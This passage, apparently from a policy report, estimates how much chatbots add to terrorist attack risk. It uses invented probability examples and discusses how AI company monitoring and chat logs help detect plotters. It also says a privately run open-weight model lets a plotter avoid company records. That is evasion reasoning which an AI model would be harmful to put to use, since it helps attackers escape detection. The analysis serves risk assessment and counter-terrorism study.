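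Researchers can't ask volunteers to build bombs, so they need a safe substitute. Hong and colleagues had a similar problem and used a virus that doesn't normally make people ill. A substitute for reconnaissance should be easier to find. Two groups of volunteers could study a building with its owner's permission, one using a chatbot and the other only a search engine. Security staff could grade their reports without knowing which group had written them. AITAC would be well placed to arrange this, and it could publish the difference between the groups' grades without publishing the reports.

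### An example with invented numbers

A simple calculation shows why people who agree about what chatbots can do may still disagree about how much danger they add. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose an attack has four steps and the plotter has a 50 per cent chance of getting through each one. If the steps are independent, his chance of completing all four is 6.25 per cent:

$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.0625$$

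Now suppose a chatbot raises his chance at one step to 80 per cent:

$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.10$$

His overall chance rises to 10 per cent. That is 60 per cent higher than before, although he still fails nine times out of ten. But if using the chatbot also adds a 30 per cent chance that the authorities catch him in time, he succeeds only 7 per cent of the time:

$$0.10 \times 0.7 = 0.07$$

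The added chance of capture removes most of the chatbot's benefit. If that chance were 37.5 per cent, he would be no better off than before, and if it were higher, he would do better without the chatbot.

The result also depends on which steps the chatbot improves. The table repeats the calculation for two other cases.

| What the chatbot changes (invented numbers) | Chance without it | Chance with it | Chance with it and a 30% risk of capture |
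|---|---|---|---|
| One step rises from 50% to 80% | 6.25% | 10% | 7% |
| All four steps rise from 50% to 60% | 6.25% | 13% | 9.1% |
| One easy step rises from 90% to 100%, others stay at 50% | 11.25% | 12.5% | 8.75% |

The second row roughly matches the view that AI helps throughout an operation, as former Boko Haram members described. The third matches the view that lack of information was never the main obstacle. In that row, even perfect advice adds very little, and the risk of capture outweighs that benefit.

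Nobody has published real figures for how often plotters fail at each step, how much a chatbot changes that, how many plotters use one, or how much using one adds to their risk of capture. MI5 may be able to estimate some of these from its own cases, but it knows little about the plotters it has never noticed.

The example also leaves out people who start planning only because AI makes an attack seem possible. If 100 people each had a 6.25 per cent chance of success, about six would succeed. If chatbots led another 50 to try and raised everyone's chance to 7 per cent, between ten and 11 would succeed, and most of that increase would come from the extra people.

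The 7 per cent figure may be too low as well. It is based on the assumption that the authorities are as likely to catch a competent plotter as an incompetent one. Careless people are probably easier to catch and more likely to fail, so many of the plotters the police stopped would never have completed an attack. In that case the true figure would be closer to 10 per cent.

GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* converts the results of AI tests into estimates of bioterrorism risk. It gives low, middle and high values from the author and from a group of reviewers. These values are still judgements, but readers can see how uncertain each person is and where they disagree.

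### Effects on detection

Chatbot logs can give police evidence about a suspect, whether or not the chatbot's answers helped him. In April 2025 the authorities in Vienna arrested an 18-year-old Islamic State supporter on suspicion of planning to attack the Israeli embassy and a Shia mosque. Broekaert and Clarke report that investigators found no imminent plot, but did find ChatGPT logs containing violent fantasies and questions about explosives.

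An AI company may notice a suspicious user well before the police seize a phone. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) cites five cases that Anthropic had recently disclosed, in which users hid which country they were in while asking Claude for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. Anthropic spotted these users anyway. The number of others it missed is unknown, and these users may not have been terrorists.

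Monitoring also produces false alarms, because plotters are so rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning an attack, and that an automated system flags 90 of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand other users. It would flag about 100,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct. The company would need people to review the flagged accounts, and some reviewers would miss plotters or report innocent users. Subrahmanian, too, warns that AI increases the risks from surveillance as well as improving counter-terrorism tools.

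A chatbot could make a plotter easier or harder to catch, depending on what he would have used instead. A chatbot conversation may reveal more than a list of searches, because people explain to a chatbot what they want and why. But it may be safer for him than a human adviser, who could be an informant or an undercover officer, and whose messages intelligence agencies could intercept. A plotter who replaces a human contact with a chatbot therefore removes one of MI5's best chances of finding him.

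Running an open-weight model privately also means that no company has a record of the plotter's chats. He still leaves other traces, since he has to buy things and travel, and police who seize his computer may find the model and saved chats. But those files will usually help only once police suspect him.

A plotter could be better off with a privately run model even if it gave him worse advice. In the invented example, a commercial chatbot raised his chance of completing one step to 80 per cent, but the added risk of capture left him with a 7 per cent chance of success overall. A weaker private model that raised his chance at the same step to only 65 per cent, with no added risk of capture, would give him an overall chance of about 8 per cent.
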